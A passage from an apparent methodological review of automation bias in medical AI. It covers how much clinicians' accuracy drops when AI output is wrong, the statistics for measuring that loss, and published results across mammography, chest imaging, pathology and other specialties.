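|---|---|---|
| Cancer feature, correctly marked by the software | +1.6 | +2.0 |
| Cancer feature, unmarked or wrongly labelled | −4.7 | −3.7 |
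| All cancer features | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| Harmless area, marked by the software | +12.3 | +4.9 |

The changes for all cancer features combined were not statistically significant, because correct marks helped readers and missing marks hurt them. These opposite effects make it unlikely that readers ignored the software. The estimates depend on one expert's judgement of where each cancer was.

All these mammograms came from women with cancer, so patient-level specificity could not measure the extra suspicion of harmless areas. Patient-level scoring can also hide missed lesions. If the software marks only one of two neighbouring lesions, a reader who acts on the mark and overlooks the other lesion still recalls the woman. This does little harm if both are views of the same tumour, but a second tumour could change her treatment.

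Scoring by lesion requires rules for deciding when a reader's mark counts. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) used outlines of each cancer based on biopsy reports. A reader detected a cancer by placing a mark inside its outline in either view and rating it high enough for recall. Any recall of a healthy breast was a false alarm. Under these rules, the average sensitivity of 1,258 readers was 83.2%, compared with 87.5% when they only had to recall the correct breast.

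The team ignored readers' marks outside the outline in breasts with cancer, because those marks might have been on other cancers that nobody had found. A study of AI errors should count these marks separately, since false AI marks may have prompted them.

### Separating a changed threshold from changed discrimination

Signal detection theory assumes that each case raises some level of suspicion in the reader, who reports disease if the suspicion exceeds a threshold. Discrimination is how well the reader's suspicion separates diseased from healthy cases. A common measure of it is d′ ("d-prime"):

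**d′ = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)**

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A reader with 84% sensitivity and 50% specificity has a d′ of about 1. A reader with 50% sensitivity and 84% specificity has the same d′, and so discriminates equally well, but has a stricter threshold for calling a case abnormal.

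If sensitivity and specificity both fall on the same mix of cases, a changed threshold can't be the only cause. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second reader's final decisions had 90.7% sensitivity and 83.6% specificity after a human first opinion, and 85.2% sensitivity and 79.5% specificity after an AI first opinion. The corresponding d′ was 2.3 after the human opinion and 1.9 after the AI opinion.

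The measure can mislead when investigators apply it only to cases where the AI was wrong. In that group, every diseased case is unflagged and every healthy case is flagged. A reader who starts to require more evidence to call disease in unflagged cases, and less in flagged ones, will seem to have become worse at recognising disease. Investigators can avoid this by comparing diseased and healthy cases that had the same kind of AI output. The table shows this comparison for Radiologist 2, who followed the boxes on the lung X-rays.

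| X-rays compared | d′ without boxes | d′ with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| AI-wrong: lesions without a box, healthy with one | 0.6 | −1.9 |
| No box: lesions and healthy | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Box: lesions and healthy | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Among X-rays with the same display, Radiologist 2's discrimination was no worse than before, although the first row suggests that it fell below chance. The radiologist apparently used a much stricter threshold for X-rays without a box and a more lenient one for X-rays with a box. The radiologist still missed real lesions, but a less careful search is a poor explanation, because it would probably have lowered d′ on the X-rays without boxes. With only 12 X-rays in two of the four groups, this is more an illustration than a finding.

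The same model can be used to estimate roughly how much of the lost sensitivity a stricter threshold could explain in the study of ten screening readers. A shift large enough to raise specificity from 21% to 39% on the healthy women the AI flagged would also lower sensitivity from 71% to about 52% on the cancers the AI missed, which is more than half of the 32-point loss. This calculation assumes that the AI's marks on healthy women had no effect. If those marks encouraged recalls, the shift in threshold must have been larger to outweigh them, and it would explain even more of the loss.

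Calculating d′ from one sensitivity and one specificity also assumes that readers' suspicion is normally distributed with the same spread for diseased and healthy cases. If readers rate their suspicion on a scale instead of answering yes or no, investigators can check that assumption by plotting the ROC curve for each kind of display. The formula also fails when sensitivity or specificity is 0% or 100%, as often happens in small groups. For instance, the inexperienced readers in the aneurysm study had a sensitivity of 100% with AI.

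Readers also miss a larger share of cases as disease becomes rarer, as Wolfe points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). In ordinary screening, where disease is rare, even readers working without AI may therefore find fewer of the cancers that the AI misses, so the AI's misses could lower their sensitivity by less.

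## How many AI-wrong cases a study needs

Most reader studies have few AI-wrong cases, and separating false alarms from missed findings splits them into even smaller groups. *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* describes the typical radiology study as having 4 to 10 readers, 25 to 100 diseased cases and 25 to 100 healthy ones. An AI that is wrong 5% of the time would make between two and ten errors in such a study. Recruiting more readers is often easier than finding more AI errors, but it helps much less.

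### Why extra readers don't replace extra cases

Suppose J readers each read the same K AI-wrong cases with and without AI. Each pair of answers scores 1 for a harmful switch, −1 for a beneficial switch and 0 otherwise. The average score is the loss, L, and its variance is approximately:

**variance of L = case variance/K + reader variance/J + residual variance/(JK)**

Case variance measures how much the loss differs between cases. For example, a believable wrong output may mislead almost every reader, while an absurd one may mislead none. Reader variance measures how much the loss differs between readers. Residual variance covers everything else, such as a particular reader's difficulty with a particular kind of case and random variation in answers. Adding readers shrinks the reader and residual terms but not the case term, because every new reader sees the same K wrong outputs.

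In a hypothetical study, the standard deviations are 0.30 for cases, 0.08 for readers and 0.45 for the residual. With ten readers and 14 cases, the variance of the estimate is 0.30²/14 + 0.08²/10 + 0.45²/140, or 0.00643 + 0.00064 + 0.00145 = 0.00852. The standard error is the square root of this, 0.092, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±18 percentage points. Three quarters of the variance comes from the cases.

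| Readers | AI-wrong cases | Pairs of answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 140 | ±18 points |
| 30 | 14 | 420 | ±17 points |
| 7 | 60 | 420 | ±11 points |
| 10 | 60 | 600 | ±10 points |

Tripling the number of readers reduces the ±18 margin by less than two points, and even an unlimited number would leave it at ±16. An investigator who treated the 140 pairs of answers as independent would report ±9, about half the correct width. Even ±18 is slightly too narrow, because the multiplier of 1.96 assumes a well-estimated variance. With 14 cases, the t distribution's multiplier of about 2.16 is more appropriate and gives ±20.

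These standard deviations imply that about 30% of answers change between right and wrong. The share was 28% for the photographs with wrong advice in the eardrum study and 12.5% in the hoarseness study. When fewer answers change, the total variance is smaller and the interval is narrower.

A study can also have too few readers. With ten readers, the reader term alone keeps the interval at about ±5 points, however many cases they read. In an example from *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in ROC area requires 134 cases with eight readers or 213 with five. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough. The paper recommends at least four readers for conclusions about readers in general.

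Readers don't all have to read the same cases. *Expanding to Arbitrary Study Designs* (2023) describes designs in which investigators assign readers to random batches of cases or give each reader a random workload. If each of the ten readers in the invented study read 14 different AI-wrong cases, the study would cover 140 cases. The number of answer pairs would still be 140, but the interval would shrink from ±18 to ±10. However, 140 AI errors with a known diagnosis are hard to find. Splitting the readers into two groups of five, each with its own 14 cases, requires only 28 errors and gives ±14.

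### Three published losses

The table shows the loss on AI-wrong cases in three studies. The last column is calculated from the published counts as if every pair of answers were independent. That assumption is wrong, but the calculation shows how precise the studies seem.

| Study | Readers | AI-wrong cases | Pairs of answers | Loss | Naive 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eardrum photographs | 259 | 3 | 777 | 16.7 points | 13 to 20 |
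| PulmoFoundation trial | 8 | 15 | 120 | 6.7 points | 0.2 to 13 |
| Hoarseness study | 32 | 55 | 264 | 8.7 points | 5 to 13 |

For the hoarseness study, Hou and colleagues published an interval that allows for the clustering of answers by reader and patient. It runs from 1.2 to 18.6 points, about twice the width of the naive interval. About 60 independent pairs of answers would give an interval that wide, so the study's 264 pairs provided little more information than one independent pair for each of its 55 patients would have.

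In the table, the PulmoFoundation loss appears just distinguishable from zero. If cases, readers and residual accounted for the same shares of its variance as in the invented study, the interval would run from about −5 to 19 points. The true shares could differ, but with 15 cases the naive interval is almost certainly too narrow.

The eardrum study has by far the most readers (259) but provides the least information about AI errors in general, because it has only three AI-wrong cases. With a case standard deviation of 0.30, three photographs give an interval of ±34 points even with unlimited readers. Estimating the variance from only three cases raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 4.3, which widens the interval to about ±75 points. The study therefore shows that these three wrong suggestions misled people, but not how much a different wrong suggestion would mislead them.

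None of these studies chose its number of AI-wrong cases to achieve a given precision. Hou and colleagues state that they did no formal sample-size calculation and used the records and readers they had.

### Which analyses generalise to new cases

A statistical analysis treats readers and cases as either fixed or random. If cases are fixed, the result applies only to the cases in the study. If they are random, they are treated as a sample, and the confidence interval includes the uncertainty about other cases of the same kind. The same applies to readers. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* urges authors to say which populations their conclusions cover, and notes that they often don't.

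Treating observers as fixed or random can change whether a result is significant. *Evaluation of deep‐learning image reconstruction for chest CT examinations* had five observers rate image quality and treated them as fixed because there were so few. When the analysis was repeated with observers treated as random, the intervals widened and some differences were no longer significant. For AI errors, whether cases are treated as fixed or random matters more.

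Hedman and colleagues used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare each participant's accuracy with and without AI. This test allows for differences between participants but treats the photographs as fixed, as does a paired t test on readers' accuracies.

In a **bootstrap**, the investigators repeatedly draw a new sample from their own data, with replacement, and measure how much the result varies. They have to resample both readers and cases for the interval to cover new readers and new cases. Hou and colleagues drew readers and patients independently 5,000 times, keeping each reader's two answers about a patient together. This method counts the residual variance about three times, so it tends to give intervals that are too wide. In the invented study with 14 cases, it would give roughly ±20 points. With very few cases, the intervals are instead too narrow. For example, resampling three photographs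 understates the case variance by a third, and one draw in nine consists of the same photograph three times.

A mixed-effects logistic regression usually includes the case-easiness term described earlier as a random intercept for each case. To estimate the loss, it also needs a random slope, which lets the effect of the AI output differ between cases. Without the slope, the model assumes that every wrong output changes the odds of a correct answer by the same factor, and the interval leaves out most of the case variance in the formula above.

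In the hoarseness study, the regression's interval for the odds ratio of a wrong card is 0.36 to 0.86, well away from 1, but the bootstrap interval for the same loss only just excludes zero. The methods differ in several ways, but it may partly explain the difference that none of the three models Hou and colleagues report for their main result lets the card's effect vary between patients. Letting it vary requires a random slope, and with 10 or 15 AI-wrong cases, a model with that slope may fail to converge or may estimate the slope's variance as zero, which produces the narrow interval again.

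**Generalised estimating equations (GEE)** estimate the average effect and allow for correlated answers within clusters that the investigator defines, but they assume that different clusters are independent. Guo and colleagues used each combination of pathologist and case as a cluster in their overall analysis, which treats 5,264 pairs as independent. For analyses of single tasks, they used the eight pathologists as clusters. Neither choice allows for correlation between different pathologists' answers on the same slide, so neither gives a confidence interval that generalises to new cases.

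Clustering by case would solve that, but it would treat the pathologists as fixed. The usual GEE standard errors are also too small when there are few clusters (fewer than 40, by a common rule of thumb). For a simple average over eight clusters, a correct interval would be nearly 30% wider than the usual one. Anyone clustering on 15 AI-wrong cases should use a small-sample correction.

**Obuchowski–Rockette methods** start with one result per reader and condition, such as ROC area, and model the correlations that arise because readers share cases. They can treat both readers and cases as random, and they work for sensitivity, specificity and accuracy on AI-wrong cases. Investigators often use them for only some outcomes. *Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography* used an Obuchowski–Rockette method for sensitivity and specificity but a Mann–Whitney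 test for accuracy, which does not account for the same readers judging the same cases. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* used an Obuchowski–Rockette method for ROC area and mixed models for accuracy.

These methods correct for having few readers, but not for having few cases. They do this through the degrees of freedom, which set the multiplier for the interval. For the ten readers and 14 cases in the invented study, the published formula gives about 150 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 1.98. With only 14 cases, the degrees of freedom should be about 13, which gives a multiplier of 2.16.

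Investigators can check any of these analyses with a much simpler one. They average the loss over all readers for each AI-wrong case, then calculate an ordinary t interval from the K averages. In the invented study, this gives about ±19 points. This method treats the readers as fixed, but when every reader reads every case, it can't count 14 cases as 140. If a more elaborate model gives a much narrower interval, the investigators should find out why.

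### Interactions and subgroups

Many studies use a test of interaction to check whether the effect of AI differs between AI-right and AI-wrong cases. In the hoarseness study, the interaction odds ratio was 3.86 (95% confidence interval 2.33 to 6.39). Like the difference in differences, this ratio combines gain and loss, so a significant interaction is not evidence of a loss. The estimate of L and its confidence interval measure harm directly.

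Comparing two kinds of AI error takes far more cases than estimating one overall loss in accuracy. If the 14 cases in the invented study are seven false alarms and seven misses, the interval for the difference between the two losses is about ±35 points, even if readers don't differ in how they respond to the two kinds.

When a study compares two groups of readers on the same cases, a case that misleads everyone affects both groups, so the case term largely cancels and the number of readers becomes the main limit. Hou and colleagues tested whether readers' agreement with the AI rose more at some professional levels than at others. It rose by 34.7 points among trainees and 4.7 among chief physicians, and the ordinary model gave P < 0.001. When the model allowed individual readers to respond differently to the card, P increased to 0.073. There were 800 pairs of answers, but only six trainees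 and six chief physicians.

Testing many subgroups also produces false findings. With ten independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one P value below 0.05 is 40%. The Holm method corrects for this by multiplying the smallest P value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. In the hoarseness study, the P value for the difference between how often readers adopted right and wrong advice was the second smallest of four, so the correction tripled it from 0.049 to 0.147. Guo and colleagues made no correction and described their subgroup results as hypothesis-generating, which is reasonable if nobody later cites them as findings.

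### Estimating power by simulation

Power is the chance that a study will detect a loss of a given size. If the true loss in the invented study is 15 points, the formula gives a power of about 37% with ten readers and 14 cases, 43% with 30 readers and 14 cases, and 85% with ten readers and 60 cases.

The formula is only approximate for right-or-wrong answers and small numbers, so investigators should also simulate the study. They choose an unaided accuracy, a true loss, and how much both vary between cases and readers. A computer then generates a full set of simulated answers and analyses it with the planned method. They repeat this a few thousand times, and the power is the share of repetitions in which the interval excludes zero. Simulations of reader studies usually start from the Roe and Metz model, which generates suspicion ratings that investigators can turn into yes-or-no answers with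 a threshold.

The simulation should also include runs in which the true loss is zero. A sound method will give a significant result in about 5% of them. If this happens in 15%, the method's intervals are too narrow for that number of cases, and the investigators can change the method before they have real data.

The case variance is the hardest input to estimate, and a pilot with five AI-wrong cases can't estimate it reliably. In simulations of a related reader-study analysis, *Three-way Mixed Effect ANOVA to Estimate MRMC Limits of Agreement* (2021) found that variance estimates became steadier as the number of readers and cases increased. Earlier studies would be a better source, but few publish the variances. Until more do, investigators can run the simulation with low, middle and high values, and plan for the high one if feasible.

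### A non-significant loss

With ten readers and 14 AI-wrong cases, an observed accuracy loss of 10 points has an interval from −8 to 28. The result isn't significant, but it is compatible with a loss of more than 25 points. Any observed loss below 18 points would be non-significant in that study, so a finding of "no significant automation bias" would reflect the small number of cases more than the readers' behavior. Calculating the study's power afterwards adds no information beyond the interval.

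To show that the loss is acceptably small, investigators need to set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they would accept, before the study. The loss is acceptably small by this standard if the upper end of its 95% interval falls below the margin.

One way to set the margin is from the number of extra wrong diagnoses a hospital would tolerate. Suppose it would accept at most two per 1,000 cases because of wrong AI output, and the AI is wrong on 20 of every 1,000. The margin is then 2/20, or 10 percentage points. This method makes the margin too wide when AI errors are rare. If the AI were wrong on only 5 cases per 1,000, the margin would be 40 points, and clinicians could lose most of their ability to catch an AI error without failing the test. A second limit is therefore sensible, such as capping the margin at a set share of readers' unaided accuracy on AI-wrong cases. The cap also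 prevents a test that no result could fail, such as a 30-point margin in the PulmoFoundation trial, where unaided accuracy on these cases was only 28% and so could not fall by 30 points.

The number of AI-wrong cases a study needs depends on how far the true loss is below the margin. With a margin of 10 points, a true loss of zero and the standard deviations of the invented study, 80% power requires about 174 AI-wrong cases with ten readers, or 105 with twenty. If the true loss is 5 points, ten readers can't reach that power with any number of cases, and 40 readers would need about 600. Studies outside this field also need many cases. *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) aimed to show that a computer model performed similarly to human readers, within a margin, and calculated that it would need at least 640 cases with four readers.

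Few reader studies will contain that many AI errors, but most can still report the upper end of the interval, which a hospital can compare with its own margin. In the hoarseness study, the upper end is 18.6 points, which is within a margin of 20 points but not one of 10.

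## How large the measured losses are across specialties

When AI output is wrong, clinicians in most published experiments lose between 7 and 35 percentage points of accuracy. These studies differ in much more than specialty. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested hospital clinicians with a biased AI model. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* and AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describe experiments with chest images. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* and *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) each report a trial in which physicians saw altered advice from ChatGPT.

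| Specialty and study | Readers | AI-wrong cases | Errors | Compared with | Right without AI | Right with wrong output | Loss in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography, Alberdi and colleagues | 39 | 20 missed cancers | natural | other readers | 57% | 39% | 18 |
| Mammography, Taib and colleagues | 10 | 14 missed cancers; 14 false alarms | natural | earlier session | 71%; 21% | 39%; 39% | 32; −18 |
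| Mammography, Dratsch and colleagues | 27 | 12 | injected | | | 20% to 46% | |
| Mammography, Pesapane and colleagues | 6 | 60 | injected | earlier session or first answer | | | |
| Breast imaging reports with risk estimates | 20 | 15 | injected | same reports, fitting advice | | 67% | |
| Chest X-ray, lung cancer | 5 | 4 missed cancers; 8 false alarms | injected | separate session | 97%; 49% | 67%; 14% | 30; 35 |
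| Chest X-ray, explanation types, RSNA | 220 | | injected | | | 24% to 26% | |
| Chest imaging, language models, AuntMinnie | 10 | 24 or 73 | natural | first answer | | | |
| Hoarseness, Hou and colleagues | 32 | 55 | natural | first answer | 39% | 30% | 8.7 (1.2 to 18.6) |
| Lung pathology, Guo and colleagues | 8 | 15 | natural | separate session | 28% | 22% | 6.7 |
| Eardrum photographs, Hedman and colleagues | 259 | 3 | injected | first answer | 41% | 25% | 16.7 |
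| Medical genetics, Sümer and colleagues | 31 | 6 | natural | first answer | | | 21 |
| Acute respiratory failure, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* | 259 | 23 patients | natural | same patients, no AI | 62% | 50% | 12 |
| Acute respiratory failure, Jabbour and colleagues | 457 | 3 per reader | biased model | cases without AI | 73% | 62% | 11.3 (7.2 to 15.5) |
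| Written cases, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 44 | 3 | injected | correct advice | | | |
| Written cases, Qazi and colleagues | 72 | 3 | injected | same advice with warnings | | | |

In rows that list missed cancers and false alarms separately, the accuracy figures are sensitivity for missed cancers and specificity for false alarms. Many of the empty cells are in the unaided column, and the loss can't be calculated without the unaided figure.

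### Acute respiratory failure

Two of the larger experiments tested American clinicians who treat acute respiratory failure, a serious shortness of breath. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have any combination of them.

Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians written cases with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Without AI, 73.0% of their diagnoses were right. Predictions from a standard AI model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. That drop measures the overall harm from a biased model. It may be smaller than the loss on the cases the model gets wrong, because a biased model can still be right about a particular patient.

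Jabbour's team studied wrong predictions directly in a second experiment, reported in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. A real AI model scored 45 real patients from 0 to 100 for each of the three causes, producing 135 predictions. The team selected 28 predictions, in 23 patients, that were nearly all wrong. The 259 clinicians first judged three patients alone and then six with AI. About half saw every prediction for those six patients. The others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any of the 28. The table covers only the decisions to which these 28 predictions applied.

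| What the clinician saw | Right treatment decisions | Treated without need | Needed treatment but not treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Mostly wrong prediction | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 41% | 42% |

When the AI deferred instead of showing its wrong predictions, the extra unnecessary treatment disappeared, but clinicians still left more patients untreated than they did without AI. They had all confirmed beforehand that a deferral gave no indication of whether the patient had the condition. The team suggests that some still took it as a sign that the condition was absent, or that the conditions with visible predictions came to mind more easily. Deferred cases are therefore not equivalent to unaided cases, and using them as the baseline would have put the loss at 5 points instead of 12.

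The fall from 62% to 50% is statistically significant (P < 0.001). However, the statistical model treated the effect of a wrong prediction as the same for every patient, so the result is less certain for new patients than the P value suggests. The team found the same pattern in diagnostic accuracy, which it had registered as its main outcome.

Without AI, nurse practitioners and physician assistants were slightly more accurate than physicians (66% versus 62%), but their accuracy fell more (18 percentage points versus 10). Lower skill on these cases therefore doesn't explain their larger loss. The comparison was exploratory, and the team didn't test it for significance.

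The losses in the two experiments are almost the same, at 11 and 12 points. Since the experiments shared a research team, a disease and a type of written case, the similarity is better evidence that the result is repeatable than that it applies elsewhere.

### Explanations and persuasive reasons

Regulatory guidance has called for AI models to explain their output so that clinicians can catch errors. In the experiments that tested this, explanations did little to reduce the harm from wrong output.

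Jabbour and colleagues gave half their participants image-based explanations. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians with the biased model were right 63.9% of the time with explanations and 61.7% without them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2 percentage points, so explanations could have slightly reduced accuracy or recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to the biased model. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Sarah Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

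The geneticists in Sümer and colleagues' study also lost about 21 points of accuracy whether or not they saw explanations. Explanations lowered their confidence a little more when the AI was wrong, by 0.15 points on a five-point scale compared with 0.06.

The chest X-ray experiment that RSNA describes, led by Drew Prinster and Amama Mahmood, compared two kinds of AI explanation. The 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight X-rays with the patient's history and advice from a simulated AI. Local explanations put a box around the suspicious area, while global explanations showed similar images from earlier cases.

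| Explanation | Right when the advice was right | Right when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Local (box on the image) | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Global (similar cases) | 85.3% | 26.1% |

When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes were 7.5 points more accurate than those who saw similar cases. When it was wrong, they were 2.5 points less accurate, a difference too small to interpret without a confidence interval. Physicians also decided faster whether to agree with the advice when they saw a box. As in the Dratsch experiment, nobody read the images without advice, so the drop of 59 to 69 points between the right-advice and wrong-advice columns does not measure how much wrong advice reduced accuracy.

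Readers may find a language model's written reasons harder to resist than a box drawn on the image. Jiyoung Song of Seoul National University Hospital led a 2026 experiment, reported by AuntMinnie, in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-rays, CT, MRI or PET scans. In one arrangement, ChatGPT-5 used patient details and a radiologist's written description of the images, and got 76% of the diagnoses right. In the other, the older ChatGPT-4o used patient details and the images themselves, and got 27% right. AuntMinnie attributes the improvement to the written descriptions, but the model also changed, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

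Song's team also rated the quality of the reasons given for each suggestion. Better reasons made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) and more likely to accept a wrong one (1.71). If readers accepted 40% of wrong suggestions with weak reasons, an odds ratio of 1.71 would mean they accepted 53% with stronger ones. In one case, the model mistook a rare, harmless-looking tumour of the lung lining for a sarcoma and gave reasons that scored 4 out of 5. Four of five readers accepted the sarcoma diagnosis.

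Greater expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (0.54). These ratios describe acceptance, though, and can't be converted into lost accuracy.

### Altered advice from ChatGPT

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is the randomised trial of optional ChatGPT advice described earlier. Its 44 physicians worked in Pakistan and had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes for the six cases, and the advice from ChatGPT-4o was altered for one group to contain errors in three of them. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, required these errors to be subtle but identifiable by a trained doctor.

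| Outcome | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages appear to cover all six cases, including the three where both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the unadjusted difference in first-choice diagnoses was about 29 points on the altered cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those physicians, the difference among them would be about 41 points. This rough estimate combines the gain from sound advice with the loss from wrong advice.

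Qazi and colleagues gave 72 physicians advice from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, again inserting errors in three of six cases. This time both groups saw the errors, but one group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light rating of the advice's accuracy from three other language models. That group's reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The warnings therefore helped, but the trial had no group without errors and none without AI, so it could not measure how much the errors lowered accuracy or how much of that loss the warnings reversed.

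### How much is due to the specialty?

Measured losses probably differ less between specialties than the table suggests. The four mammography studies alone include a loss of 32 points and an apparent gain of 18, a wider spread than across all the other specialties, and both figures come from the same ten readers. A claim such as "radiologists lose more than pathologists" would depend almost entirely on which studies someone picked.

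The Prinster and Mahmood experiment is the closest to a direct comparison, since radiologists and other physicians read X-rays under the same rules. Both groups accepted or rejected advice faster when it came with a box. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) found in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* that faulty AI could mislead clinicians at every level, including experts. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, summarise an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice lowered clinicians' accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert.

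Task difficulty accounts for some of the differences, because readers who are less accurate without AI have less accuracy to lose. The next table therefore divides each loss by unaided accuracy to give the net share of right answers that readers lost.

| AI-wrong cases | Right without AI | Loss in points | Net share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung pathology | 28% | 7 | 24% |
| Hoarseness | 39% | 9 | 23% |
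| Eardrum photographs | 41% | 17 | 40% |
| Chest X-ray, false alarms | 49% | 35 | 71% |
| Mammography, missed cancers (2004) | 57% | 18 | 32% |
| Respiratory failure, wrong predictions | 62% | 12 | 19% |
| Mammography, missed cancers (2026) | 71% | 32 | 45% |
| Respiratory failure, biased model | 73% | 11 | 15% |
| Chest X-ray, missed cancers | 97% | 30 | 31% |

The pathologists' accuracy fell by the fewest percentage points, but they lost a larger share of their correct answers than the clinicians in either respiratory failure experiment. These shares still range from 15% to 71%, so difficulty explains only part of the variation in losses.

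Difficulty also depends on how investigators chose the cases. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (*When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, 2026) searched for skin images that several AI models all misclassified. Human accuracy fell sharply on these images and experts agreed with each other less, partly because of poor image quality. A reader study that used such images would find a small loss, because readers would have little accuracy to lose. In the study by Sümer and colleagues, by contrast, three geneticists confirmed that each photograph, including those the AI got wrong, showed a fairly typical example of its syndrome. Experts could probably recognise many of those faces without AI, so they had more accuracy to lose.

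**The comparison reading** also affects the measured loss. The losses of 30 points or more come from studies that compared separate sessions, in which readers could see the AI output before forming an opinion. Where readers gave a first answer without AI, the losses were 9, 17 and 21 points. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment that also supports an effect of order. Physicians deferred more to a language model's explanations when they saw them before making their own judgement. But the pathologists also read in separate sessions and lost only 7 points, so other factors must affect the loss too.

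**Plausibility** is harder to compare, because few investigators measured it. The table gives at best weak support for the expectation that injected errors, which investigators usually write to look believable, cause larger losses than natural ones. The injected errors that had an unaided comparison caused losses of 17 to 35 points. The natural errors caused losses of 7 to 32 points, except for the false alarms in Taib and colleagues' study, on which readers improved. Song's odds ratio for the quality of reasons is better evidence, because it compares suggestions within one experiment.

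**The number of possible answers** affects how much accuracy a reader can lose to wrong advice. Guessing is right half the time on a yes-or-no question but only about 14% of the time with seven options, so a reader who follows wrong advice instead of guessing loses 50 percentage points in the first case and about 14 in the second. With more than two options, wrong advice can also help, because a reader who started with a different wrong answer may reconsider, although this rarely led to the right diagnosis in the hoarseness study.

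The scoring method also affects the size of the measured loss. In the ChatGPT-4o trial, physicians also earned points on the reasoning score for weighing the evidence and choosing sensible next steps, so they could accept a wrong diagnosis and still keep some of the points. This may be why the adjusted difference was smaller on that score (14.0 points) than for the first-choice diagnosis (18.3).

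To isolate the effect of specialty, investigators would have to keep these features the same. For example, they could ask radiologists, pathologists and dermatologists the same kind of yes-or-no question, use equally plausible errors on cases with similar unaided accuracy, and give every group the same comparison reading.

### Could the results be pooled?

There may be no published pooled estimate of how much accuracy clinicians lose when the AI is wrong. Meta-analyses such as *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* pool studies of clinicians working with AI, but an overall change in average accuracy combines gains on some cases with losses on others.

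Pooling the published losses would be misleading. A standard fixed-effect meta-analysis assumes that every study estimates the same true loss, and it gives more weight to studies with narrower intervals. Pooling the eardrum, pathology and hoarseness studies this way would give a loss of about 14 points, but about two thirds of the weight would go to the eardrum study, which included three photographs that the AI got wrong. This calculation uses the published interval for hoarseness and, for the other two studies, intervals that treat every pair of answers as independent.

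The genetics study would cause the same problem. Its published standard deviations give an interval of about 10 to 33 points for the loss with predictions alone. That interval accounts for differences among the 18 geneticists in that group, but not for how the loss might change with photographs other than the six used.

A random-effects meta-analysis allows the true loss to differ between studies, which is more realistic. Its average would still depend on which experiments researchers had run, and because it would combine mammography software, ChatGPT and an invented eardrum classifier, it would not describe any tool a hospital uses. The estimated spread between studies would be more useful because it shows how far a new study's result could be from the average. With results from −18 to 35 points, that range would be very wide.

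Readers' individual answers would be a better basis for comparing specialties than published averages. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyses several datasets of this kind, including one from an experiment in which dermatologists decided whether to biopsy a skin lesion, saw advice from a model with 83% accuracy, and decided again. With similar data from several specialties, investigators could use one definition of an AI error, calculate the share of correct answers that readers abandoned, and compare cases of similar difficulty. Separate results for missed findings and false alarms would be more useful than one overall figure.

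### What newer systems change

The 2004 mammography result and the evidence from practice that Roy and colleagues cite both involve outdated software. In the evidence from practice, Fenton and colleagues found an ROC area of 0.871 with computer-aided detection and 0.919 without it. Present-day systems differ from these older ones in their accuracy and in what they show the reader.

More accurate AI makes fewer errors, but the evidence so far doesn't suggest that clinicians resist the remaining ones better. In the 2004 study, readers lost a net 32% of their right answers on cancers that the old software missed. In the 2026 study by Taib and colleagues, which used a current commercial system, readers lost 45%. These results suggest that the problem persists with newer software. They don't show that it has grown, because the two studies used different cases and designs, and the later one had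 only 14 missed cancers.

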